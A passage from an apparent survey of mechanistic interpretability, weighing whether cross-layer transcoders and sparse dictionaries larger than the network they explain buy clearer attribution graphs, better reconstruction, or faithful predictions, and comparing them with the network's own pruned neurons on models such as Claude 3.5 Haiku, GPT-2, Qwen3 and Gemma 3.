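Larger dictionaries can also make graphs easier to follow. For an analogy prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues compared their 10-million-latent CLT with single-layer transcoders that had the same number of latents. The network has 17 MLPs, so by the formula (L+3)/4 the CLT had five times as many parameters. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the single-layer transcoders' graph. One path in the single-layer graph passed through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the CLT merged into latents in the first layer. The CLT removes this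 repetition from the graph, but it needs extra decoders that readers never look at.

The shorter path may also be less faithful to the network. In the single-layer graph, latents for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph is easier to follow but doesn't show this, so it leaves out part of the mechanism if the network does work this way.

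### What the reader of a graph still depends on

A graph with 55 nodes is short partly because it leaves out the computation needed to find the active latents. Finding the 235 latents active on a token requires running the encoders of all 30 million. The graph also covers only one prompt, and a different prompt may need any of the other latents, so the graph doesn't replace the full dictionary.

Inactive latents can also matter to the explanation. In Haiku, latents for familiar people or questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" latents. Explaining why the model invents a fact requires knowing why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but the graph shows only active latents. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". This method works when the researcher already suspects what is missing;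 otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive latents to consider.

Each attribution graph also covers only one prompt. In their review of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues call these graphs "execution traces", as opposed to general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it adds any two numbers. It also takes attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show the interesting part, which is that attention went to the name because "Aunt" came before it.

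Readers could do without a new graph for every prompt if they could read the connections between latents once and for all. These connections exist. For a latent s in one layer and a latent t in a later one, the direct connection is

V_st = (sum of the decoder vectors that s writes between the two layers) · (encoder vector of t)

V_st is the same for every prompt. With 10 million latents spread evenly over 17 layers, there are about 47 trillion such pairs. Most of the values are interference, because all latents share the residual stream. Two latents that are never active together can have a large V_st that has no effect on what the network does. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that makes the model name a game, and many of them were to latents that were unrelated or hard to interpret.

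They got more sensible lists by weighting each connection by how the latents behave on real text:

V_st × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

a_s and a_t are the strengths of the two latents. The weighting removes pairs that never occur together. It also handles suppression badly, because a latent is rarely active at the same time as one it reliably switches off. The connections were clearest when Ameisen and colleagues restricted the study to a narrow task. For two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, they charted the connections among 2,931 latents, and most were interpretable. Connections across the whole dictionary remained difficult to understand. The reading argument therefore holds for one prompt or a small family of prompts, but so far not for the whole network.

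### Lookup tables in place of a rule

The main objection to the unfolding argument also comes from addition. On the prompt 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found pathways in Haiku that estimate the size of the sum and others that work out its last digit. The last-digit pathways pass through latents that each cover a particular combination of inputs. For example, one latent covers a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes sums ending in 5. A dictionary needs up to 100 such latents to cover every pair of final digits.

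One rule can replace the table's 100 entries. The ten digits are placed around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and added by adding their angles. For 6 and 9, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. As Lindsey and colleagues recount in the review, Kantamneni and a co-author presented evidence that transformers do something similar, representing numbers along a helix and adding them by trigonometric operations. The attribution graphs for the same task show the table but not the helix.

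The review calls this "shattering". Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information about the activations but not their geometry, so a smooth curve can end up as many separate latents. This also happens outside addition. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 small used a latent that is active only if the year ends in a number close to 11. The network may have a general way of comparing years, but the dictionary describes it as a set of narrow cases. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that some features might be curved surfaces rather than single directions. Some such surfaces cannot be uniquely described by a finite number of directions, which might explain why latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow. The dictionary's size would then reflect how finely it divides the surface and would be a poor measure of how much the network has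 learned.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues consider the lookup table accurate in a sense but inefficient. They expect that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take "an astronomical number of features" and many more parameters than the model has. They also found signs that wider transcoders respond less like the original MLP to small changes in the input. Their paper is a preliminary report that introduces a rival to the transcoder, so they had some incentive to find fault with the transcoder. But they all worked on transcoders at Anthropic, and they are criticizing their own earlier results.

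The table is not purely an artefact, however. A latent's activation depends on a sum of its inputs, and Ameisen and colleagues show that this limits what it can detect. If f is the value before the threshold, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because each side adds up the same four contributions. A latent that fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 has a positive total on the left, so it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and some intermediate step has to combine them first. The network's own neurons work under the same constraint.

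Experiments on the network also roughly agree with the table. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping its estimate of the size. Reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92. The helix account also has gaps, because some of the important latents, such as those for sums that begin with 95, have no description in terms of circles. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels, with the table listing what happens on each input and the helix account explaining why. The helix account is better if the aim is a short explanation, but training a sparse dictionary doesn't find it.

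### Describing the network together with its data

If the aim is a short description, a sceptic can argue that it would be simpler to train a smaller network that performs equally well, or to delete the weights that matter least, than to use a dictionary.

The usual reply is that an explanation has to describe the network together with the data it processes, not just the network. If superposition is real, the same weights carry out different computations depending on which features are present in the input, and the explanation has to cover which computation occurs when. A smaller network of equal ability would presumably do the same computations, packed more tightly. Its file would be shorter, but the explanation of what it does with the data would be about as long, and the tighter packing could make that explanation harder to work out.

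The network and its data together are much larger than the network alone. Every token passes through every block, so a full record of the computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a full record of training data passing through the network would be far more than 20 times the network's size. In GPT-2 small, the record for one token would have to include what happened at 85 million weights. With a dictionary on each of the 12 layers and 32 active latents in each, the same token has 384 entries. Given enough text, even a dictionary several times larger than the network can therefore yield a shorter account than the full record.

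The reply depends on a restriction its defenders have not stated. If any program counts as a description, the network's weights plus the text already describe everything the network does with the text, and the bit calculation for GPT-2 showed that this description is hard to beat. Dictionaries do better only if the description has to list which parts are active on each input, without requiring the reader to run anything. The result then depends on what counts as a part. If every input has its own latent, each input's description is as short as possible, but the dictionary grows in step with the data and explains nothing. The compression has to come from reusing latents, so that a new input is a new combination of familiar ones, which is also the condition that separates unpacking from memorising.

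One could measure compression by counting the connections in a circuit that imitates the network on the data. Dictionaries would do well by this measure if each latent had only a few connections, but interference gives almost every pair of latents a nonzero weight, so someone first has to decide which weights to discard. Another option is proof length, which Gross and colleagues measured only for very small networks.

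The shortest description may not be the most understandable. Bricken and colleagues first tried to choose their dictionaries by minimising the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but gave this up because the total did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed. Dictionaries with hundreds of active latents and little error could score better than sparser ones with more error. In later work on MNIST digits, the shortest code did have sensible pen strokes for latents, but images of digits are far simpler than the activations of a language model.

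### What a person would have to read

All of these arguments measure dictionaries in numbers, but people understand latents through labels. Labeling the Haiku CLT's 30 million latents at ten words each would take 300 million words. Reading those labels at 250 words a minute would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

The labels for a dictionary can take up much less storage than the network, even when the dictionary is many times larger than the network. Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 small has 589,824 latents and 27 times as many parameters as the network. Ten words for each latent would make 5.9 million words, or about 35 megabytes of plain text. That is about a seventh of the 249 megabytes the network takes up at 16 bits per parameter.

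Nobody could reproduce the network's computation from a catalogue of its latents' labels, because the labels are too vague. Ameisen and colleagues write that their interpretations are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a latent is active. They made mistakes even with addition. From examples in ordinary text, they took the latent for "6 plus 9" to be one for sums ending in 5, because a 5 came next. They could correct this because they could plot the latent's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. No such list of cases exists for a latent that responds to a particular kind of refusal.

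Checking labels also costs far more than storing them. In one method, a large language model predicts from the label alone how active a latent will be on each token. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing this naively for 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. At the same prices, 30 million latents would cost $3.8 to $7.5 million per text. Prices have changed since then and cheaper approximations may exist, but the cost still grows in proportion to the number of latents.

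Even a complete and accurate catalogue of latents would not explain how they work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether listing all the features in a model is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. Ameisen and colleagues take a small step towards a shorter account by sorting related latents into groups called supernodes. For example, their 18-layer model, which is smaller than Haiku, completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so one group can stand for all three. The researchers form these groups by hand for each prompt, and a dictionary that splits its latents more finely requires more grouping.

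Whether a dictionary larger than the network compresses anything depends on what is supposed to become shorter. The dictionary doesn't compress the weights, but it can compress a long record of activations if some reconstruction error is acceptable. It also compresses the computation on one prompt into a graph of dozens of nodes, although the reader still needs the network and the dictionary, and the graph doesn't explain attention. A person studying that prompt then has less to keep in mind. This saving disappears when they want to understand the whole network, because they need the labels of all the latents and a usable account of the connections between them.

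## How much accuracy the added parameters buy

No large published dictionary reproduces its network exactly, which might have justified having more parameters than the network. In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the error of their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 in terms of training compute. They replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it. The resulting predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Prediction loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the loss rose much less than this figure might suggest. But this increase came from a single SAE at one layer, whereas a replacement model replaces every MLP.

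### Reconstruction error and size

The most direct measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If y is an MLP's true output, ŷ the reconstruction and ȳ the average output, then

FVU = average of |y − ŷ|² / average of |y − ȳ|²

A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0%, and one that always outputs the average has an FVU of 100%. For a CLT, researchers average FVU over all layers.

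| Network and CLT | Latents in total | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU | 1.18 million | 452 | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, TopK in each layer | 1.18 million | 360 | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, TopK across layers | 1.18 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The first two rows are from Ameisen and colleagues, who report a normalized reconstruction error that may differ slightly from FVU. The other three are from Zhuo and colleagues. The networks and the training data differ, so only the Qwen rows can be compared directly.

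More latents reduce the error. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents on the 18-layer model, and the larger ones had lower error at roughly the same L0. In Haiku, both the error and L0 fell as the CLTs grew. The larger CLTs also trained for more steps, so size alone doesn't account for the improvement.

Zhuo and colleagues report that for Qwen3-8B-Base, each doubling of the latents lowers the error by about 11% of its current value. At that rate, halving the error from 27% to 13.5% would take six doublings (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5). The CLT would grow from 94 billion parameters to 6 trillion, more than 700 times the size of Qwen3-8B-Base. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds that far.

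Better training can reduce error as much as a larger dictionary does. All three Qwen CLTs have the same number of parameters, yet the JumpReLU version has a higher error even though it uses more active latents. By the 11% rule, the gap between 32.2% and 27.1% is equivalent to about one and a half doublings in dictionary size. This is partly because 41% of the JumpReLU latents were dead, compared with about 3% in the TopK versions. However, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs in the GPT-2 experiments of Lindsey and colleagues, who warn that it needs careful tuning.

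Averaging over layers also hides large differences in error. With ten active latents in every layer, the Qwen CLT left 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and less than 4% in the last, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Choosing the 360 strongest latents across the whole network instead moved more of them to the middle layers and lowered the error there by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, but raised it in the last nine layers. Explanations of what the model does in its middle layers therefore rest on a poorer reconstruction than the 27% average suggests.

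### Running the dictionary in place of the MLPs

Reconstruction error measures each layer's accuracy on correct inputs from the original network. In a replacement model, however, an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT wasn't trained on inputs with such errors.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model and the original network gave the same most likely next token. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million latents, the two agreed on 50% of prompts. Smaller CLTs did worse, and so did single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents.

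The 50% measures agreement on moderately difficult tokens, so it is not an estimate of agreement on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues sampled short passages at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, leaving out its books. They kept only cases in which the original network predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. Requiring a correct prediction removes tokens that the network got wrong, many of which are hard to predict, and on those the two models might have agreed less often. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, on which the replacement model would probably have agreed more often.

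The test is also strict, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, because one error anywhere in the computation can change the answer. A CLT may capture most of the relevant mechanism and still fail. Even so, succeeding on half of these tokens is a modest result for a dictionary of this size.

Errors build up in image models too. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 12-layer image networks of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. These networks use one token for each patch of a picture and another that summarizes the whole picture. For the network with larger patches, the CLTs explained about 89 to 91% of the variance on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. Replacing the MLP outputs for the patch tokens changed 2.5% of the classifications when done in the last two layers and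 35% when done in all 12. For the summary token, the CLT could replace the MLP outputs at every layer without much loss.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Because whole-model agreement gives no credit for partly correct explanations, Ameisen and colleagues also score attribution graphs by how much they depend on error nodes. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs, so a reader can't trace an influence back past it.

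To compute the scores, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The scaled edges can then serve as probabilities for a random walk backwards from the output. Each step moves to one of the current node's inputs, with stronger inputs more likely, and the walk ends at a prompt token or an error node.

- The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it equivalently as the fraction of paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through latents.
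- The completeness score, used earlier to compare pruned graphs, is the influence-weighted share of the nodes' input that does not come from errors.

Completeness gives partial credit for each step, whereas the replacement score requires the entire path to be free of errors.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues compare a CLT with single-layer transcoders:

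| Dictionary | Latents in total | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 10 million | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Single-layer transcoders | 10 million | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for one example, but the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also scored higher on average over 260 prompts. Switching from single-layer transcoders to a CLT helped more than any other change tested. Adding latents brought large but diminishing gains.

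The two scores give very different impressions of the CLT's advantage. In completeness it is almost nothing, and in replacement it is large. Path length can explain most of the difference. If every step back has the same chance of avoiding an error, the replacement score should be roughly the completeness score raised to the power of the number of steps. The average path lengths in the capital-city example were 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the single-layer transcoders, which gives

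CLT: 0.80^2.3 = 0.60

Single-layer transcoders: 0.78^3.7 = 0.40

These are close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is rough because it combines path lengths from one prompt with scores from another. But it suggests that the CLT's individual steps are hardly more accurate, and that it scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps where an error can occur. Shorter paths are a real improvement only if the network's own computation takes as few steps.

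The comparison also uses equal numbers of latents, but the CLT has five times as many parameters. Judging whether the CLT uses those extra parameters well requires a comparison with equal numbers of parameters.

### Equal parameters and equal cost

Lindsey and colleagues compared single-layer transcoders with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on GPT-2 small, using 2¹⁷ latents per layer for the single-layer transcoders and 2¹⁵ for the CLTs to roughly equalize the parameter counts. They trained each design on 100 million tokens at several sparsity levels and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts.

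The CLTs generally did better than the single-layer transcoders at the sparsity levels that matter for reading graphs (at most a few hundred active latents per token), but Lindsey and colleagues describe the transcoders as "not dramatically worse". They found the same ranking on Llama-3.2-1B. So CLTs keep an advantage at equal parameter counts, though it is much less impressive than the gap between 0.61 and 0.37.

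The experiment is limited by its short training runs, which used a thirtieth of the 3 billion tokens that Ameisen and colleagues used for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model. Longer runs might favour one design over the other. The replacement score also rewards short paths, which a CLT produces by design. But the matched CLT has only a quarter as many latents (about 393,000 compared with 1.57 million), so even if the two designs were equally accurate, the CLT would leave far fewer latents to label.

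Anthropic's comparison instead holds training compute equal, which is a similar constraint because compute grows with the number of parameters. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better than single-layer transcoders on some metrics and about equally well on others. They did not use sparse kernels, which would have helped the CLTs more than the single-layer transcoders. They conclude that CLTs do at least as well for the same compute, but add that other groups could get interesting results from single-layer transcoders if they find these easier to train.

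Both comparisons show that much of the CLT's apparent benefit at equal latents comes from having more parameters, and that single-layer transcoders can recover much of that benefit by using the same number of parameters for more latents. Neither comparison shows that the CLT's extra decoders are useless.

### When the measures disagree

Within one design, lower reconstruction error usually goes with a higher replacement score, but this isn't always true between designs. In the GPT-2 experiments of Lindsey and colleagues, adding a skip connection to single-layer transcoders lowered the reconstruction error without raising the replacement score. A skip connection passes on everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers. All of its output can reduce the measured error, but only the part that comes from earlier latents counts toward the replacement score.

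Training a replacement model to match the network's final predictions can also make the graph less complete. Lindsey and colleagues further trained a set of single-layer transcoders with skip connections so that the replacement model's predictions would match GPT-2's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the unexplained variance hardly changed, and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

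*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* has another example, from 300 conversations. One of its SAEs had a slightly higher reconstruction error than another (0.167 compared with 0.162) but better completeness and replacement scores. A claim that added parameters improved accuracy therefore needs to specify the measure. Knowing the sparsity also helps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that the replacement score can reach 1 without any dictionary if the graph uses all of the network's own neurons.

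### Predicting the effects of interventions

All of these scores measure how well a dictionary accounts for what the network did on a given input. An explanation should also predict what would happen if something inside the network changed. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions with the local replacement model, which matches the original network exactly until something inside it is changed.

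They made the same change to the residual stream at one token in both models, for example by changing the strength of a latent in an early layer, and kept attention patterns fixed. To isolate the effect in each model, they subtracted the activations without the change from the activations with it. They then compared the two effects layer by layer.

One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The squared difference between them was about 40% of the squared size of the true effect. Most of this error comes from the difference in direction, because a cosine of 0.8 produces an error of at least 36% at any scaling. The discrepancy then grew from layer to layer.

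Larger CLTs predicted the direction of the effect slightly less well than smaller ones, and their errors in predicting its size were more severe over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the errors in size. In the original network, a disturbance that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the denominator, which limits the disturbance. In the local replacement model, the denominator is fixed and does not limit it. This could explain why the errors in size grow, but not why larger dictionaries predict the direction less well.

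Single-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarity. One layer after the change, their error was lower than the CLT's, but in the largest versions it accumulated slightly faster over several layers. The extra decoders therefore give no clear advantage on this test.

Ameisen and colleagues got better results on a less demanding test. On 20 prompts, they switched off latents one at a time and compared the effect on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs show fairly well which latents affect which others. They are less reliable for how strong those effects are, especially between latents many layers apart.

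As the number of latents grew from 300,000 to 10 million, reconstruction improved steadily, but predictions of the effects of interventions stayed level or got worse. Of the results here, this one fits least well with the view that a larger dictionary is a better copy of the network. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no reconstruction error on its training data could compute its outputs in a different way from the network.

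### How a CLT can skip a step

A small constructed network shows how this can happen. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and has to detect whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines the results:

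i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. So the network first compares within each pair and then combines the comparisons.

The researchers set this network's weights by hand, so they knew the correct explanation in advance. They trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a latent in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table instead, with a first-layer latent for each of the four inputs whose answer is 1. Each of these latents wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer.

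A single latent can recognise one of these inputs directly. For example,

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Its second decoder vector then writes the answer to the second layer. In an attribution graph, the inputs would lead straight to the answer, and the comparison that the network makes on the way would appear to be a side effect.

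The difference appears outside the 16 training inputs. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the network's first neuron gives 2 and its final neuron gives 1, but four lookup latents of the kind described above all give 0. A perfect reconstruction on the training inputs therefore doesn't guarantee the right prediction on other inputs.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. For an input with the answer 1, following the network's own steps takes three active latents, one for each pair and one for the combination. The lookup table needs only one. Its extra decoder vector costs little, because the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for each latent is

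tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

Here a is the latent's strength, c is a constant and W joins all of the latent's decoder vectors into one vector. If a latent writes equally strongly to 16 layers instead of one, the length of W rises by a factor of √16, or 4, and the penalty rises by at most the same factor. Activating 16 separate latents would incur 16 times the penalty of activating one. A TopK function has no such penalty, and in the version that Zhuo and colleagues use, a longer W even makes a latent more likely to be selected.

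A lookup table needs a latent for each combination of inputs, so a larger dictionary has more room for such a table than a small one. This may partly explain why larger CLTs predict the effects of interventions no better than smaller ones, although nobody has tested the connection.

Language models show signs of the same tendency. When the researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, its first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Single-layer transcoders with matching training had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs from an open CLT for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all direct contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while in graphs from single-layer transcoders they were spread across the model's full depth. Zhuo and colleagues found that their Qwen CLT had an average of 13.8 active latents in its third layer and only 0.9 in its last. They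 too attribute the high number in early layers to the fact that writing to later layers adds little penalty.

This evidence is indirect. A CLT should have many early latents if the network computes a feature early and then only repeats or amplifies it, because CLTs are designed to merge such repetitions. But a CLT that skipped real intermediate steps would show the same pattern, and the two cases are hard to tell apart without a known correct explanation. Changing the penalty may not prevent skipping. One developer penalized each layer's decoder vector separately in CLTs for Qwen3 models and saw little change in how the active latents were distributed.

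Critics of the toy example asked whether the skipped step matters if the CLT's output is right. One argued that an unfaithful explanation is a problem only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers welcomed the test but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness. They replied that two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, so agreement on every input wouldn't show that the methods are the same.

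Another critic thought that a one-step CLT could be a legitimate account of the toy network, and that the researchers' example from Gemma showed only that a CLT had missed one feature in a middle layer. The researchers answered that the network has two steps by construction, and that a CLT is meant to show how the network reaches its answer. They see the missing feature as an example of what the training objective encourages, but agreed that they needed more cases to show this for real language models.

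## Decompositions that stay closer to the network's own size

Researchers replace MLPs with transcoders because individual neurons are hard to interpret. One alternative is to work with the neurons anyway, which adds no parameters because they are already in the network. Other methods split up the network's weights, use larger units than latents, or train a new network that is easier to interpret.

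### Keeping only the strongest neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski test how far the neurons of gated MLPs can stand in for transcoder latents. The activation of neuron i in such an MLP is

a_i = σ(g_i) × u_i

where g_i and u_i are the values from the neuron's two input vectors and σ is the nonlinear function. When a neuron is strongly active, g_i is nearly always positive, but u_i is about equally often positive or negative. With a positive u_i the neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two input vectors, and with a negative one to their difference. The researchers therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. On every token they keep the strongest 32, 64 or 128 units in a layer and set the others to zero, which turns the MLP into a narrow TopK transcoder made of the network's own weights.

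Pruning alone works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, it leaves more than 100% of the variance unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the normalization step after each MLP in this model is the cause. To correct the pruned output, they multiply it by a d-by-d matrix, which they initialize as the identity and train on about 164 million tokens to match both the MLP's true output and the original network's predictions. After this correction, the network with pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original than the network with transcoders. The same pattern appeared in the other models they tested. The pruned neurons' reconstruction error remained higher than the transcoders'.

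The difference in size is very large. Gemma 3 4B has d = 2,560 and 10,240 neurons per layer:

Trained map: 2,560² = 6.6 million parameters

MLP: 3 × 2,560 × 10,240 = 78.6 million

262k transcoder: 2 × 2,560 × 262,144 = 1,342 million

The transcoder has 17 times as many parameters as the MLP and about 205 times as many as the map. Over all 34 layers, the maps total 0.22 billion parameters and the transcoders 45.6 billion, more than 11 times the model's nominal size. The neurons also depend on the MLP's own weights, but the map adds only 8% to the MLP's parameter count. If no normalization step separates the map from the MLP's second matrix, multiplying the two into a single matrix removes even that addition.

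Adding a skip connection, with another 6.6 million parameters, closes some of the gap in reconstruction error (all of it, according to the paper's appendix) but does not improve the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the comparison favours the neurons because the map's training rewarded matching the network's predictions, and the usual transcoder training does not. Transcoders for GPT-2 also came closer to the network's predictions after such training, so a fair test would use it for both methods.

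### Latents that copy neurons

Transcoders also contain many of the neurons they were meant to improve on. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so such a match is not due to chance, though at 0.7 about half of each vector's squared length still lies in other directions.

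Neuron features are a minority of the latents but are active far more often than the rest. In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, they make up 7% of the latents in one Gemma Scope 2 transcoder set and 53% of the active ones. They exceed 50% of active latents in the later layers in seven of the study's 13 sets of dictionaries, and reach 14% in the lowest, for Qwen3-1.7B.

The copying can be wasteful. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, 97,000 of the 262,144 latents are neuron features at the looser threshold. The MLP there has 21,504 neurons, or 43,008 units when split by sign, so there is an average of more than two copies per unit. The copies alone have about 1.04 billion weights, three times as many as the MLP.

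To see what extra width adds, the researchers trained TopK transcoders of five widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active latents per token. They trained each width twice from different random starts and looked for latents that appeared in both runs.

| Latents | Parameters | In proportion to the MLP | Neurons matched | Latents found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
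| 32k | 0.17 billion | 2.1 times | 78% | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65k | 0.34 billion | 4.3 times | 87% | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128k | 0.67 billion | 8.5 times | 90% | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256k | 1.34 billion | 17 times | 93% | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1M | 5.4 billion | 68 times | 93% | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The share of neurons with a matching latent stops rising at a transcoder width of 256k. The widest transcoder has 32 times as many parameters as the narrowest, but only 2.2 times as many latents that recur regardless of the random start. It has about 22,000 of these recurring latents, slightly more than the 20,480 sign-split units in the MLP. Many of the other latents changed little during training. For latents that are not neuron features, the encoder vector had a median similarity of 0.48 to its random starting value, compared with close to zero for neuron features.

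But this instability depends on how the transcoder was trained. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262k latents on the same layer had 67,000 latents that recurred between runs, and only 13,000 neuron features. Tens of thousands of its latents therefore recur without copying a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. Gemma Scope 2 also uses JumpReLU, so the TopK figures are weak evidence that its latents are arbitrary.

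Another test compares the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP, the matrices that describe how each one's output changes when its input changes slightly. At layer 22, the Jacobian of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all other latents together reached about 0.05. In late layers generally, an equal number of the network's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder. The test covers only very small input changes, so the other latents could still be useful for larger ones.

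### Where transcoders still do better

Word pairs such as "social security" are the clearest success for transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs and, for each one, picked the single latent or neuron in the first six layers that best detected it. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 76% of the latents and none of the neurons. A combination of eight neurons could detect the pairs quite accurately, so the neurons do contain the information, but no single neuron is specific to a pair.

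Width alone does not guarantee this advantage. On Qwen3-4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder with 262k latents passed the check for only 2.6% of the pairs. A second transcoder of the same width, trained so that its first latents also worked as a smaller dictionary on their own, passed for 22%. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, passed for 20% without any dictionary.

Transcoders are also harder to replace in early layers, where neuron features are a small part of the attribution graphs. Individual neurons are easy to interpret only when they are strongly active. When a language model sorted text excerpts by the unit they activated, it did about as well with neurons as with latents on excerpts from the top of each unit's activation range, but clearly worse with neurons on excerpts from the whole range. In one example, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" using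 three layer-22 neurons that each respond to several things. Transcoder latents at the same layer combine two to four neurons into units that respond only to red.

Neurons compare well with latents on broader concepts. Across 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages, the best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B beat the best single latent on 70 and lost on 18. A small number of neurons can also explain addition, for which dictionaries produced lookup tables. Feucht and colleagues traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and switching these off cut accuracy from 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found 87 related latents in a transcoder with 131,072 latents. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 31%. Removing only the 63 whose decoder vectors closely matched one of the 28 neurons cut it to 75%, and removing only the other 24 had no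 noticeable effect.

The researchers advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below 4, apparently relative to the number of MLP neurons rather than the activation dimension. By that standard, the 16k transcoders for Gemma 3 27B are too narrow, since they are smaller than the MLPs they replace. To meet it, each layer's transcoder would need about 86,000 latents, and a full set across all layers would have 57 billion parameters, twice as many as the model.

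### Circuits made of neurons

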